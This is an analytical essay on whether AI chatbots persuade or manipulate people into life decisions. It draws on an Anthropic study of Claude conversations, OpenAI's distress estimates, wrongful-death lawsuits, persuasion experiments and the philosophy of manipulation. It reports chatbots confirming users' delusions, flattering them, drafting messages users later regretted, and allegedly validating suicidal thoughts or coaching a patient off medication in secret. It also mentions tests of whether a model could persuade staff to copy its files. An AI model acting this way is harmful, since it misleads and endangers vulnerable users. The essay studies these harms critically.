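Chat records avoid some of these problems, because they include people who never fill in a rating or talk to a reporter. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used AI models to classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

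The researchers were looking for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation gives someone false beliefs, replaces their own moral judgements with Claude's, or leads them to act against their own values. The models graded each conversation's potential for each of these, from none to severe. Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

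About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, a much higher share than for most topics. For software, the share was under 1%. But "potential" is broad enough that a conversation can be graded as moderate when a user repeatedly asks Claude what to do about her boyfriend, even if the advice is sensible and she ignores it.

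In one group of relationship conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. A summary of this group, written by a language model, describes users who decided to end relationships because of Claude's judgements. If the summary is accurate, Claude changed these users' life decisions, but the study's own classifier found no conversation that week in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries and scores sometimes contradict each other. We also can't tell how many of these partners were abusive, or how many users had already decided to leave.

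The researchers separately looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values. One group of about 50 had messaged partners, relatives or people they were dating with text that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately. The summary illustrates what people said with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are not exact quotes. Some recipients blocked or rejected the sender.

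These figures don't measure how often people regret following Claude's advice. The classifier uses expressions of regret as one of the main signs of these cases, so it mostly misses people who followed the advice and were happy with the result. It also misses people who regretted a message but never told Claude, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably lower bounds.

That is plausible, but classifier errors could push the figures in either direction. The researchers report that the classifier's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. With only four levels, that is a lenient test, because grading a "moderate" conversation as "severe" counts as a success.

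Signs that users had adopted false beliefs Claude had supported were more common, appearing in about 720 conversations (0.048%). Some of these users ended relationships, moved home or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them. Most expressed no regret because they still held the false beliefs, so counting regrets can miss the most serious cases. For example, a woman who leaves her husband because she wrongly believes he is spying on her may stay grateful to the chatbot for as long as she believes it.

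In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only where users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, often with signs of regret. People can approve of a conversation because it misled them, and Samin's 24 ratings have the same problem on a much smaller scale.

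However, Claude rarely invented these beliefs. Users usually arrived with a suspicion and asked Claude to confirm it. Claude did, and they built on its answer. It isn't clear from the records whether they would have acted on the same suspicion anyway, but agreeing with users' suspicions seems to be a more common danger than arguing them into new beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. The researchers don't attribute the increase to any single cause.

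### Distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users show more than one of these signs.

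| What the company counted | Estimate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | Conversations |
| Claude: signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% | Conversations |
| Claude: signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | Conversations |
| ChatGPT: explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Weekly users |
| ChatGPT: signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | Weekly users |
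| ChatGPT: possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Weekly users |

The two companies' figures can't be compared directly. One person can have dozens of conversations in a week, so a rate per conversation could be much lower or higher than the rate per user, depending on how many conversations the affected people have.

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated from 800 million weekly users that 1.2 million were having conversations that suggested suicidal plans, and 560,000 were showing signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new estimates of distress. If the rates had stayed the same, the number having conversations that suggested suicidal plans would have risen to about 1.35 million.

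These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Any large population includes some people who are suicidal or psychotic, and many may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in trouble. A rise in the figures could even be a good sign, if people who had previously told nobody started telling a chatbot that directed them to help.

The estimates are also very sensitive to errors, a problem OpenAI compares to testing for a rare disease. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds all 700 but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will add about 1,000 false alarms. The company would then report 0.17% instead of 0.07%, even though its detector was right about 99.9% of the time.

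OpenAI also says that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80% in these kinds of conversation. That is probably an improvement in what ChatGPT writes, but OpenAI didn't report what happened to users afterwards, so it isn't evidence that fewer of them harmed themselves.

### The lawsuits

The most serious claims come from families who are suing OpenAI. Matt and Maria Raine sued in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's denial, in which the company argues that, to the extent anything caused the death, Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to it.

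At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI to proceed together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), though other accounts put the number at 12. The plaintiffs' request discussed eight of the cases, and five of those concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordination lets one court handle the evidence and legal questions that the cases share. It doesn't mean the court has accepted any of the claims.

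In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026, including eight from state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They might be able to prove that without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular person's decision, so a victory could leave the causal question open.

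One of the private suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives his family's account. They say he had no history of mental health problems and had used ChatGPT only occasionally until January, when he asked it about Stoic philosophy. They allege that over the next three months it steered him towards nihilism and reinforced harmful ideas about life and death, and they say police investigators identified these conversations as a contributing factor. If the account is accurate, his history makes some other explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

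Two other cases are about medical treatment. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents sued on 27 October (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for stopping the medication without a doctor's approval and urged her to hide it from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since withdrawn the model she used, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. It had not yet answered the allegations in court. In the other case, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

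These cases fit the definition of a life decision better than almost anything in the experiments. If the records show that Wan followed a detailed plan written by ChatGPT, the evidence of influence would also be much more specific than in Katie Moran's break-up, because taking the same steps in the same order would be hard to explain as a coincidence. A court would still have to consider whether Wan had already decided to stop her medication and wanted help only with how to do it.

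OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment because the first documents in a lawsuit often leave out relevant circumstances. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right that complaints are selective, since plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote from months of conversation. As the cases proceed, both sides should be able to present fuller chat records, medical histories and witnesses. Lawsuits could then provide the best available evidence about individual decisions, much better than newspaper interviews. The cases had not reached that point in late 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

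We would learn little about how common such harm is even from a complete set of court records, because many people who are harmed never sue. The records would also omit good outcomes, such as a chatbot persuading someone to see a doctor.

### Reports of delusion

Several plaintiffs say that ChatGPT gave them delusions or made existing ones worse. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drew him deeper into delusions he had described to it.

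In the best-known case, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. One lawsuit claims that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. OpenAI tried and failed to stop that suit.

The allegations resemble what Sharma and colleagues found in records of conversations with Claude, where some users described surveillance or persecution and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". This makes it more plausible that chatbots sometimes reinforce delusions, whether or not that counts as persuasion. It doesn't show that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

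People who are becoming manic often sleep less and talk more, so someone may spend all night with a chatbot because an episode has already begun. Their family may later find thousands of messages from the weeks before the crisis and reasonably suspect the chatbot. Both explanations could be true, with the illness starting the conversations and the chatbot's agreement making the illness worse. It would help to know whether people recover faster once they lose access to the chatbot, and whether delusions are more common among users of more flattering models.

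### How many people would credit a useless chatbot?

Individual stories can seem convincing simply because there are so many of them. If a million people ask a chatbot whether to leave their partner, and a fifth of them would have left within a year anyway, 200,000 will leave even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone's choice.

The number who credit the chatbot depends on how people explain their decisions afterwards. If half of those who leave say they wouldn't have done it without the chatbot, there are 100,000 sincere but mistaken stories. If only 1% say so, there are still 2,000, far more than any newspaper could print. If 5% of the 800,000 who stay say the chatbot saved their relationship, that adds another 40,000.

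Now suppose that the chatbot raises the share who leave from 20% to 21%. It has then caused 10,000 break-ups. But if half of those who leave still credit it, the number of stories rises only from 100,000 to 105,000, a difference that readers would not notice. So a large number of stories shows mainly that many people use the chatbot.

Only a very large trial could detect this effect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between 20% and 21%, researchers would need about 25,000 people in each of two groups, or about 50,000 in total. That is roughly twenty times as many as took part in the trial of personal advice by Luettgau and colleagues.

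### Harms too rare for a trial

For rare harms, though, a trial can be more misleading than the stories. Suppose a chatbot severely harms one user in 10,000, and researchers give it to 2,000 people. There is about an 82% chance that the trial has no cases of severe harm, and the researchers could honestly report seeing none. Yet at the same rate, 90,000 out of 900 million users would be severely harmed.

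Seeing no cases among 2,000 people suggests, by the usual 95% standard, that the true rate is below about 1 in 670. That limit would be reassuring for a mild harm such as a headache, but it is far too high to be reassuring when the harm is death.

A control group doesn't solve this, because some people have a crisis without using a chatbot. Suppose that 50 people in 10,000 would have one during the study without the chatbot, and 51 would with it. In a trial with 1,000 people per group, we would expect 5 crises in the control group and 5.1 in the chatbot group. The trial would need nearly eight million people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

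Severe harm is probably concentrated in a small part of the population, which makes ordinary trials even less informative. If 1% of users are close to a mental health crisis and talk to a chatbot for hours every day, and the chatbot harms 1% of them, the overall rate is again one in 10,000. A representative trial of 2,000 people would include about 20 such users, if they agreed to take part. Trials also tend to use short conversations, but OpenAI has said it needs to strengthen its safeguards in long ones.

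Similarly, some side effects of a drug come to light only after millions of patients have taken the drug. Reports from individual patients are then a reason to investigate, even though no single report proves that the drug was responsible. The lawsuits are likewise a reason to investigate, even though a trial of 2,000 people found nothing, but counting them is not a sound way to estimate the size of the risk.

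Researchers could investigate without assigning vulnerable people to a chatbot that may harm them. They could compare how people in hospital with psychosis and similar people who are well had used chatbots before the illness began. OpenAI could also introduce each new safeguard to a random half of its users a few weeks early, then check whether those users show fewer signs of crisis. With 900 million users a week, OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could run a large enough comparison.

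## Whether the results amount to superhuman persuasion

*Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”* (Dolan, 2025) quotes in its title a claim made in July 2025 by Francesco Salvi, and describes the debate experiment of his that produced the figure of 81.7%. Salvi and his colleagues had 900 people debate subjects such as school uniforms with either GPT-4 or another participant. When GPT-4 knew basic facts such as its opponent's age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. (Odds of 64.4 to 35.6 are about 81% better than even, which explains the 81.7% figure.) Without those facts it had no significant advantage, and even with them it had none on the subjects people felt most strongly about. GPT-4 was therefore superhuman only in the sense that it was more persuasive than ordinary people, and only under some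 conditions.

The wider evidence was still mixed at the end of that year. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. It concluded that AI can match human persuaders, but its success depends heavily on how people set it up and where they use it.

### Beating the experts

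The 2026 contests are much stronger evidence of superhuman persuasion, because the AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. It also won over opponents, not only people who already half agreed. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The best objection to calling the results superhuman is that the AI won by writing more. When it had to write as slowly and briefly as coached debaters, it only tied with them. The win still counts, because people who use AI to persuade others won't slow it down to be fair to humans. But the claim of superhuman persuasion has to be narrower, because the AI's advantage should shrink wherever people can't take in more words, as in speech.

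The 48% figure also sounds more dramatic than it is. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 on the agreement scale has presumably gone from opposing a policy to supporting it without changing their mind much. Just over half of the opponents still didn't support the policy after hearing the AI's case.

### Combining the best humans

Some people who expect superhuman persuasion argue from history rather than experiments. Great salespeople, preachers and politicians can each win over certain listeners by talking. None can persuade everyone, but most people are probably susceptible to at least one of them. An AI that had all their skills, and knew which to use on whom, could persuade most people using only abilities that humans already have. Beth Barnes's GPT-3-era essay *Risks from AI persuasion* similarly treats what the most charismatic humans can achieve, given plenty of time with a person and information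 about them, as a lower bound on what is possible.

Sceptics doubt that these talents are as great as they look. Famous politicians usually rose to power once or twice, in circumstances that suited them. Salespeople succeed largely by finding the right customers and making many attempts, and hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to. A preacher who converts one listener in a hundred may have found the one who was already ready to convert.

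The argument also depends on whether different persuaders convince different people. Suppose ten persuaders can each convince 10% of the population. If their successes are independent, about 65% of people would be convinced by at least one of them, and an AI with all ten persuaders' skills could convince a majority. If all ten convince the same 10%, the AI would still convince only those people.

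The 2026 experiments offer little evidence that different persuaders have complementary talents. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6 points. Individual persuaders within each group also differed very little in ability. But averages can't show whether stories persuaded people whom facts would not have, and nobody in the experiments had a cult leader's skills or years to use them. A better test would pair people who had resisted one persuader with a second who used a different style, then count how many changed their minds.

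### A small edge over millions of people

An AI can matter even if it persuades only a small share of people. If it talks to ten million voters and changes one vote in a hundred, it changes 100,000 votes, which can decide a close election. It can also do this very cheaply, which is why even an average AI persuader worried OpenAI in 2023.

A bolder version of this argument is that an AI could look for ambitious people, help them gain power and drop those who fail, because human persuaders have taken over countries and a slightly better one should be able to do it too. Experiments on pension policy can't test this. History gives some support to both sides. Lenin's persuasion wasn't enough for years, until a war created an opening, but a patient AI could also wait for one.

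For elections, the main obstacle is getting people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness. If only 1% of those ten million voters agree to a long conversation, the 100,000 votes become 1,000, and some of those voters will have returned to their original choice by election day.

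This obstacle hardly applies to personal decisions, because people bring those to chatbots themselves. The argument is therefore a good reason to worry about chatbots that advise millions of people, but it isn't evidence that they are superhuman persuaders, because a persuader of average skill could also change many lives if it were copied a million times.

### The man who promised not to give in

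Changing a stranger's opinion of the pension age is very different from getting someone to do what they have resolved not to do. A man who writes a newsletter for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, tested the harder task on himself. In April 2025 an update briefly made ChatGPT absurdly flattering, and people online began arguing about superhuman persuasion. Manifold asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, how anyone could measure it. He suggested, not very seriously, a betting market that someone must settle as "no" unless an AI persuades them to settle it as "yes".

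The newsletter writer set up such a market for June, but let Manifold's users do the persuading, to get a human benchmark. He promised to try very hard to settle it as "no" and allowed any method except violence and other crimes. A couple of hundred people placed bets, which gave some a reason to push for "yes" and others for "no".

Users threatened him with bad ratings and offered him play money and cat pictures. One said he would eat large amounts of meat to spite vegans, and another that he would cut off his own toes. None of this worked. The writer admitted that $10,000 in charitable donations that wouldn't otherwise have happened would be enough, but that seemed like a lot for such a small bet.

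The most persistent user, Tony, sent the writer long messages every day, alternately aggressive and friendly. The messages appeared to mix AI-generated text with details from the writer's social media posts. When the two eventually met at a local forecasting event, Tony turned out to be pleasant and quite normal. He had a side bet with his son about the market, which the writer found one of the most persuasive things about the campaign.

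On the last day, several users pledged large donations to charity, and Tony made a final appeal about what a "yes" would mean to his family. The writer, exhausted from a solstice celebration, fell asleep early and settled the market as "yes" the next morning. The donations came to about $4,000, and he guessed that roughly half would have gone to charity anyway. At the start, he would have put the chance of giving in at 20%.

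No AI was trying to persuade him, so the episode is evidence about persuasion by people. It shows that a month of pressure from a crowd, combined with money and a personal meeting, can get someone to break a public promise. The writer also concluded that current AI is not superhuman at persuasion, but as one critic pointed out, his experiment couldn't show that.

Other critics said that his price was low and that he had too much control over the result, since a more stubborn person would have held out and concluded the opposite. He replied by asking what sum would have been high enough, and said the experiment would have been pointless if he had been impossible to persuade. The critics' argument is stronger. He felt some guilt about breaking the promise, but doing so raised money for charity, so he had a fairly good reason to do it. Someone who has resolved to stay in a marriage has far more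 to lose by abandoning that decision.

He thinks superhuman persuasion should mean something like getting people to do what they have deliberately decided not to do, which is still a useful description of the task. None of the 2026 contests tested that. People who opposed a policy had not necessarily resolved never to support it, and the donors had not committed to keeping their pound.

### Resistance to strangers

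Barnes argues that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate. Ancestors who were easy to talk into harmful acts would have left fewer descendants, so a stranger shouldn't be able to change someone's important actions in a short conversation. She notes that the CIA's MKUltra programme looked for extreme methods of manipulation without much success, though the effort may not have been careful. She also cites a finding that only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017.

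The large shifts in the 2026 experiments are compatible with her argument. Believing a stranger about pensions does almost no harm, and people who ignored everything strangers told them would miss a lot of useful information. Evolution would mainly have protected people from being talked into large sacrifices, and the experiments asked for no sacrifice larger than a small donation.

The argument is about short appeals from people we don't trust, so it is weaker against a chatbot that someone has used for months. Barnes makes this point herself. She thinks the main limit on human persuasion is the time a persuader can spend with each person, and that friends and partners probably influence us far more than campaigners do. An AI could have that time, and it wouldn't need to persuade anyone permanently in one conversation, as long as the person trusted it above other advisers and came back before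 the effect wore off.

Her definition of "highly competent persuasion" reflects this. A person learns that an AI may lie to them and can show them fake evidence, then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is about an even chance that the person will trust it more than other sources for the next few days. She gave a 15% chance that this would become possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She gave 30% to a companion as influential as a charismatic partner, and 30% to an assistant that people trust over their friends. She called all these numbers "very made-up".

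The month-long trials offer some support for the two milder possibilities. Personal conversations made people rely on the AI more, and flattery made them more willing to ask it for advice. But no one in either trial was told that the AI might be lying, so the trials provide little evidence about Barnes's hardest test.

### Pushing back

The Manifold writer thought his most important lesson was that persuasion is "thermostatic", meaning that the harder one side pushes, the harder the other pushes back. If so, an AI's advantage might mostly cancel out once both sides use AI. A critic offered peer pressure as a counterexample. When one friend urges someone to have a drink, others often join in, and the pressure grows without opposition. Many advertisements also provoke no reaction.

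People might also learn on their own to resist AI persuasion. In the quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, the AI became less persuasive as the questions went on. A passage quoted in Import AI (2025), a newsletter, suggests that people may have grown used to its style and more sceptical of it. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. In their own follow-up, the AI kept at least as large a share of its original effect as the humans did, which is evidence against people becoming suspicious of it afterwards.

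Counter-persuasion should offer more protection in elections than in marriages, because people can only rebut arguments they know about. Rival campaigns watch each other closely, but a husband may not know that his wife is asking a chatbot about divorce.

### Training a persuader

AI has improved quickly in mathematics partly because a computer can check an answer and use the result for training. Sceptics argue that persuasion has no such check, so developers can't improve it in the same way.

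This argument fails for opinions. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats, each followed by a question about what they now think. Researchers have also begun to reward models for being persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment that rewarded a model for a combination of persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and avoiding repetition. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a small model that learned by trial and error to persuade another AI. It also got better at persuading AI models it hadn't trained with, though it remained less persuasive than the leading models. That experiment had no human listeners, so the model's tactics may not work on real people.

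The argument is much stronger for life decisions. Barnes concedes that what people say right after a conversation may not be what they believe or act on. In the petition experiments, the AI versions that shifted opinions most didn't collect the most signatures. A developer who wanted to train on actual resignations would have to wait months for each result and need tens of thousands of users to detect a small difference between two chatbots.

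A company with hundreds of millions of users could repeat that comparison many times, which would be difficult for a university. The company already records purchases, subscriptions and return visits, so it might not try to measure break-ups. AI apps will therefore probably get better at persuading people to buy things and keep chatting sooner than at persuading them to change their lives.

### Bribes, threats and delusions

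The Manifold market also raises the question of what should count as persuasion. A large enough bribe would get most people to settle a bet, and if bribery counts, any AI with enough money is a powerful persuader. Some people dismiss superhuman persuasion because they take it to mean ordinary talk that makes everyone agree. Others have included blackmail, bribery, hypnosis and drugs from the start, so the two groups are often arguing about different things.

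Persuasion changes how someone sees their options, while a bribe or a threat changes the options themselves. The pledges on Manifold made "yes" worth about $4,000 to charity, which is closer to a trade than to persuasion. Tony's stories about his son changed only how the writer felt about the choice, so they count as persuasion. A false promise of money is also persuasion, because it changes only what the victim believes, but it is manipulation too.

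Someone worried about what an AI could make people do should care about all of these methods. An AI that can search everything a person has posted might become very good at blackmail. But success at bribery depends mostly on how much money the briber has, so it is weak evidence of whether an AI persuades better than a human.

Delusions are a harder case, because a chatbot can strengthen them with words alone. If it changes what someone believes, that is persuasion, even if nobody intended it. But Barnes observes that it seems much harder to make someone believe a particular thing than to produce a delusion to which people are naturally prone. In the Claude records, users usually arrived with the suspicion that Claude then confirmed. A chatbot can do terrible harm this way without being able to choose what anyone ends up believing. Barnes adds that decisions about whom to trust may be unusually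 easy to manipulate, as they seem to be in cults. If so, an AI could first win someone's trust and then instill other beliefs.

### Which meanings AI has met

The table applies the three meanings of "superhuman" to the experiments.

| Meaning | In typed conversation | In speech or in person | For life decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More persuasive than an average person | Yes, on policy opinions | Not tested in the 2026 contests | No comparison with human advisers |
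| More persuasive than experts | Yes, against elite debaters on policy and canvassers on £1 donations; a tie with coached debaters at human speed and length | Not tested in the 2026 contests | No comparison with human advisers |
| Able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything | No | No evidence that it can | No evidence that it can |

The "yes" in the second row applies only to the experts who took part. A reader could reasonably withhold the word "best" until an AI has also beaten leading salespeople, negotiators and politicians.

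On this evidence, AI is far from superhuman persuasion in the third sense. Even on policy questions, where people lose nothing by changing their minds, the AI failed to convince about half of its opponents, and no one in the contests was asked to act against their own interest. OpenAI's 2023 framework sketched some tests that would come closer to measuring this, such as whether a model could persuade employees to copy its files to a new location or run code with a hidden flaw, but these were only illustrations, without results.

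## When it is wrong to change someone's life decision

Whether it is wrong to influence someone's decision doesn't depend on the size of the effect. A doctor who talks a frightened patient into a necessary operation changes a major decision and usually deserves thanks, while someone who lies to break up a friend's marriage acts wrongly even if the couple would have separated anyway. An AI can therefore wrong someone without being superhuman, or even very persuasive. To judge whether influence is wrong, philosophers have mostly asked how it works and whether the person could accept it.

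We can compare their answers using an invented case. Nora, an accountant with a mortgage, resigns after a month of conversations with an app. Did the app's makers wrong her?

### Hidden influence

The influential paper *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. It contrasts manipulation with persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives, and with coercion, which leaves someone only one acceptable option. Unlike a person obeying at gunpoint, a manipulated person doesn't fully understand why she acted, because someone has secretly interfered with how she made up her mind. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and it helps them to know that particular person's weaknesses, but the definition strictly requires only that the influence be hidden.

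Their example is a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, they tempt him but don't manipulate him, because he can see what they are doing. If other friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that he will see them and worry about his weight, they manipulate him, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink. By the same reasoning, an app could manipulate Nora into resigning even if resigning was good for her.

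The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define, since nobody understands everything that affects their choices. A health warning on a cigarette packet, for example, doesn't explain the psychology that makes it work. Susser and colleagues reply that the warning isn't hidden, because people can roughly guess why it is there. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print it, hoping that smokers would drink instead, people would guess wrong and the influence would be hidden. So Nora needs to know roughly what the app is for, but not how a language model works.

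On this view, an app can manipulate someone who would have made the same choice without it. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would choose better, and feels this more strongly about his career. If they are right, an app could still have manipulated people even if a trial found no extra resignations.

They also require the manipulator to intend the influence to be hidden, so a chatbot that flatters people only because its training happened to reward agreement would not be manipulating anyone. This seems too lenient towards a company that has discovered the flattery and kept quiet about it.

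### Nagging, guilt and carelessness

A common objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that much of it is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. A teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding anything. Susser and colleagues answer that if we can't resist open pressure, it is coercion, and if we can resist but give in, bad reasons have persuaded us. Most people who have lived with someone skilled at guilt trips would doubt that these are the only two possibilities.

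The encyclopedia describes several rival accounts. Robert Noggle's early account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which someone tries to give another person false beliefs, misplaced desires or emotions that don't fit the situation. An app that made Nora more afraid of her boss than the facts justified would be manipulating her, whether or not she noticed. Other philosophers also count pressure as manipulation, as when a patient takes a drug mainly because the doctor would otherwise be upset. Noggle later tried to cover both with a theory that manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake, which can be a faulty belief or feeling, or a choice that goes against their own better judgement.

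Michael Klenk's account of manipulation fits chatbots best. He thinks manipulators are careless about whether their methods show people real reasons. A company that selects replies by how many users like them, without ever checking whether the replies contain good reasons, could be manipulating its users even if it doesn't plan to deceive them.

Most philosophers think manipulation can sometimes be justified, for example to make a terrorist reveal where a bomb is. Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because small manipulations smooth over awkwardness between people. His argument may hold for putting a nervous guest at ease, but manipulating someone into quitting a job can cost them their salary.

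### What designers would accept for themselves

Under a rule proposed in 1999, designers of persuasive technology should never try to persuade anyone of something they wouldn't consent to be persuaded of themselves. The rule draws on John Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society. A designer should imagine not knowing whether she will be persuading or being persuaded.

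The rule is easy to use, and it would stop a team whose members would be horrified if an app talked them out of their own jobs. But people differ in what they would accept. A founder who left a safe job at 25, with savings and no children, might be delighted to have an app push him into doing it again. To apply the rule fairly to Nora, he would have to imagine having her mortgage, which enthusiasts often fail to do.

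The same guidelines ban misinformation and require designers to disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes. However, they allow secrecy when disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. This exception is dangerous for life decisions because disclosure is most likely to undermine a persuader's goal when users would object to that goal, and those users most need to know about it.

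### Would she endorse it if she understood?

Another test is to let the person who was persuaded judge how it was done. Allen Wood, whom Susser and colleagues quote, says that manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they thought about them clearly and without error. We could tell Nora exactly how the app influenced her and ask whether she accepts that as a way of making up her mind. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, similarly say that a rationally persuaded person understands why her belief changed and endorses the new one, while a manipulated person feels "played".

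Whether it is wrong to change someone's decision depends on the influence itself, so the person being happy with the result isn't enough to justify it. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) gives the example of a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can enjoy the money and still think the parent should never have gambled.

But if we ask Nora after she has resigned, her answer may be a result of the persuasion. Howard discusses this problem for parents who decide for their children. She retells a story about an old clown from the Fratellini family whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The old man blessed his father for it on television. Even if the father had correctly predicted this gratitude, that wouldn't have given him permission to break his son's legs.

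L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience explains why life decisions are especially prone to this. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people things they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Paul argues that we can't choose such experiences rationally by estimating how much we will value each outcome, because we don't yet know what they will be like or what we will want afterwards. The only rational reason to choose them, she argues, is to find out. If Nora retrains as a nurse, she may come to care less about money and more about being useful. If an app had persuaded her to retrain, it would have helped to change her values in a way that led her to approve of its advice.

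Rawls made a related point about a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient give up a philosophical belief. The patient may later endorse both the new belief and the treatment, but this endorsement doesn't justify the treatment, because the treatment produced it.

### How much is later approval worth?

Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. All our values have causes. An adult may love music because their parents made them take piano lessons, but they can still say what is good about music without mentioning the lessons. Nora may likewise be able to say what is good about nursing without mentioning the app, and if she can, her approval counts for something.

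Howard's own solution is to consider how the person would feel in every relevant future, not only the one the decision produces. She uses Elizabeth Harman's case of a hearing mother deciding whether her deaf baby should have cochlear implants. The child might well grow up to be glad of either choice, so predicting that he would be glad of one can't settle which to choose. The clown's case differs because a boy with healthy legs would hardly grow up wishing his father had broken them.

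Suppose an app maker reports that 80% of users who resigned are glad they did. This is not evidence for resigning if 80% of similar users who stayed are also glad they stayed. If only 30% of them are, the figure is worth taking seriously, although people who resign may judge their lives by new standards.

People can also regret choices that transform them. Chang (2015) begins with a joke about an angel who offers the head of a philosophy department wisdom, truth or ten million dollars. She chooses wisdom, and her first wise remark is that she should have taken the money. Because such regret is possible, people's approval is some evidence that a choice was good. The evidence is weak when their approval rests on a false belief, as with the Claude users who ended relationships over imagined conspiracies and felt no regret.

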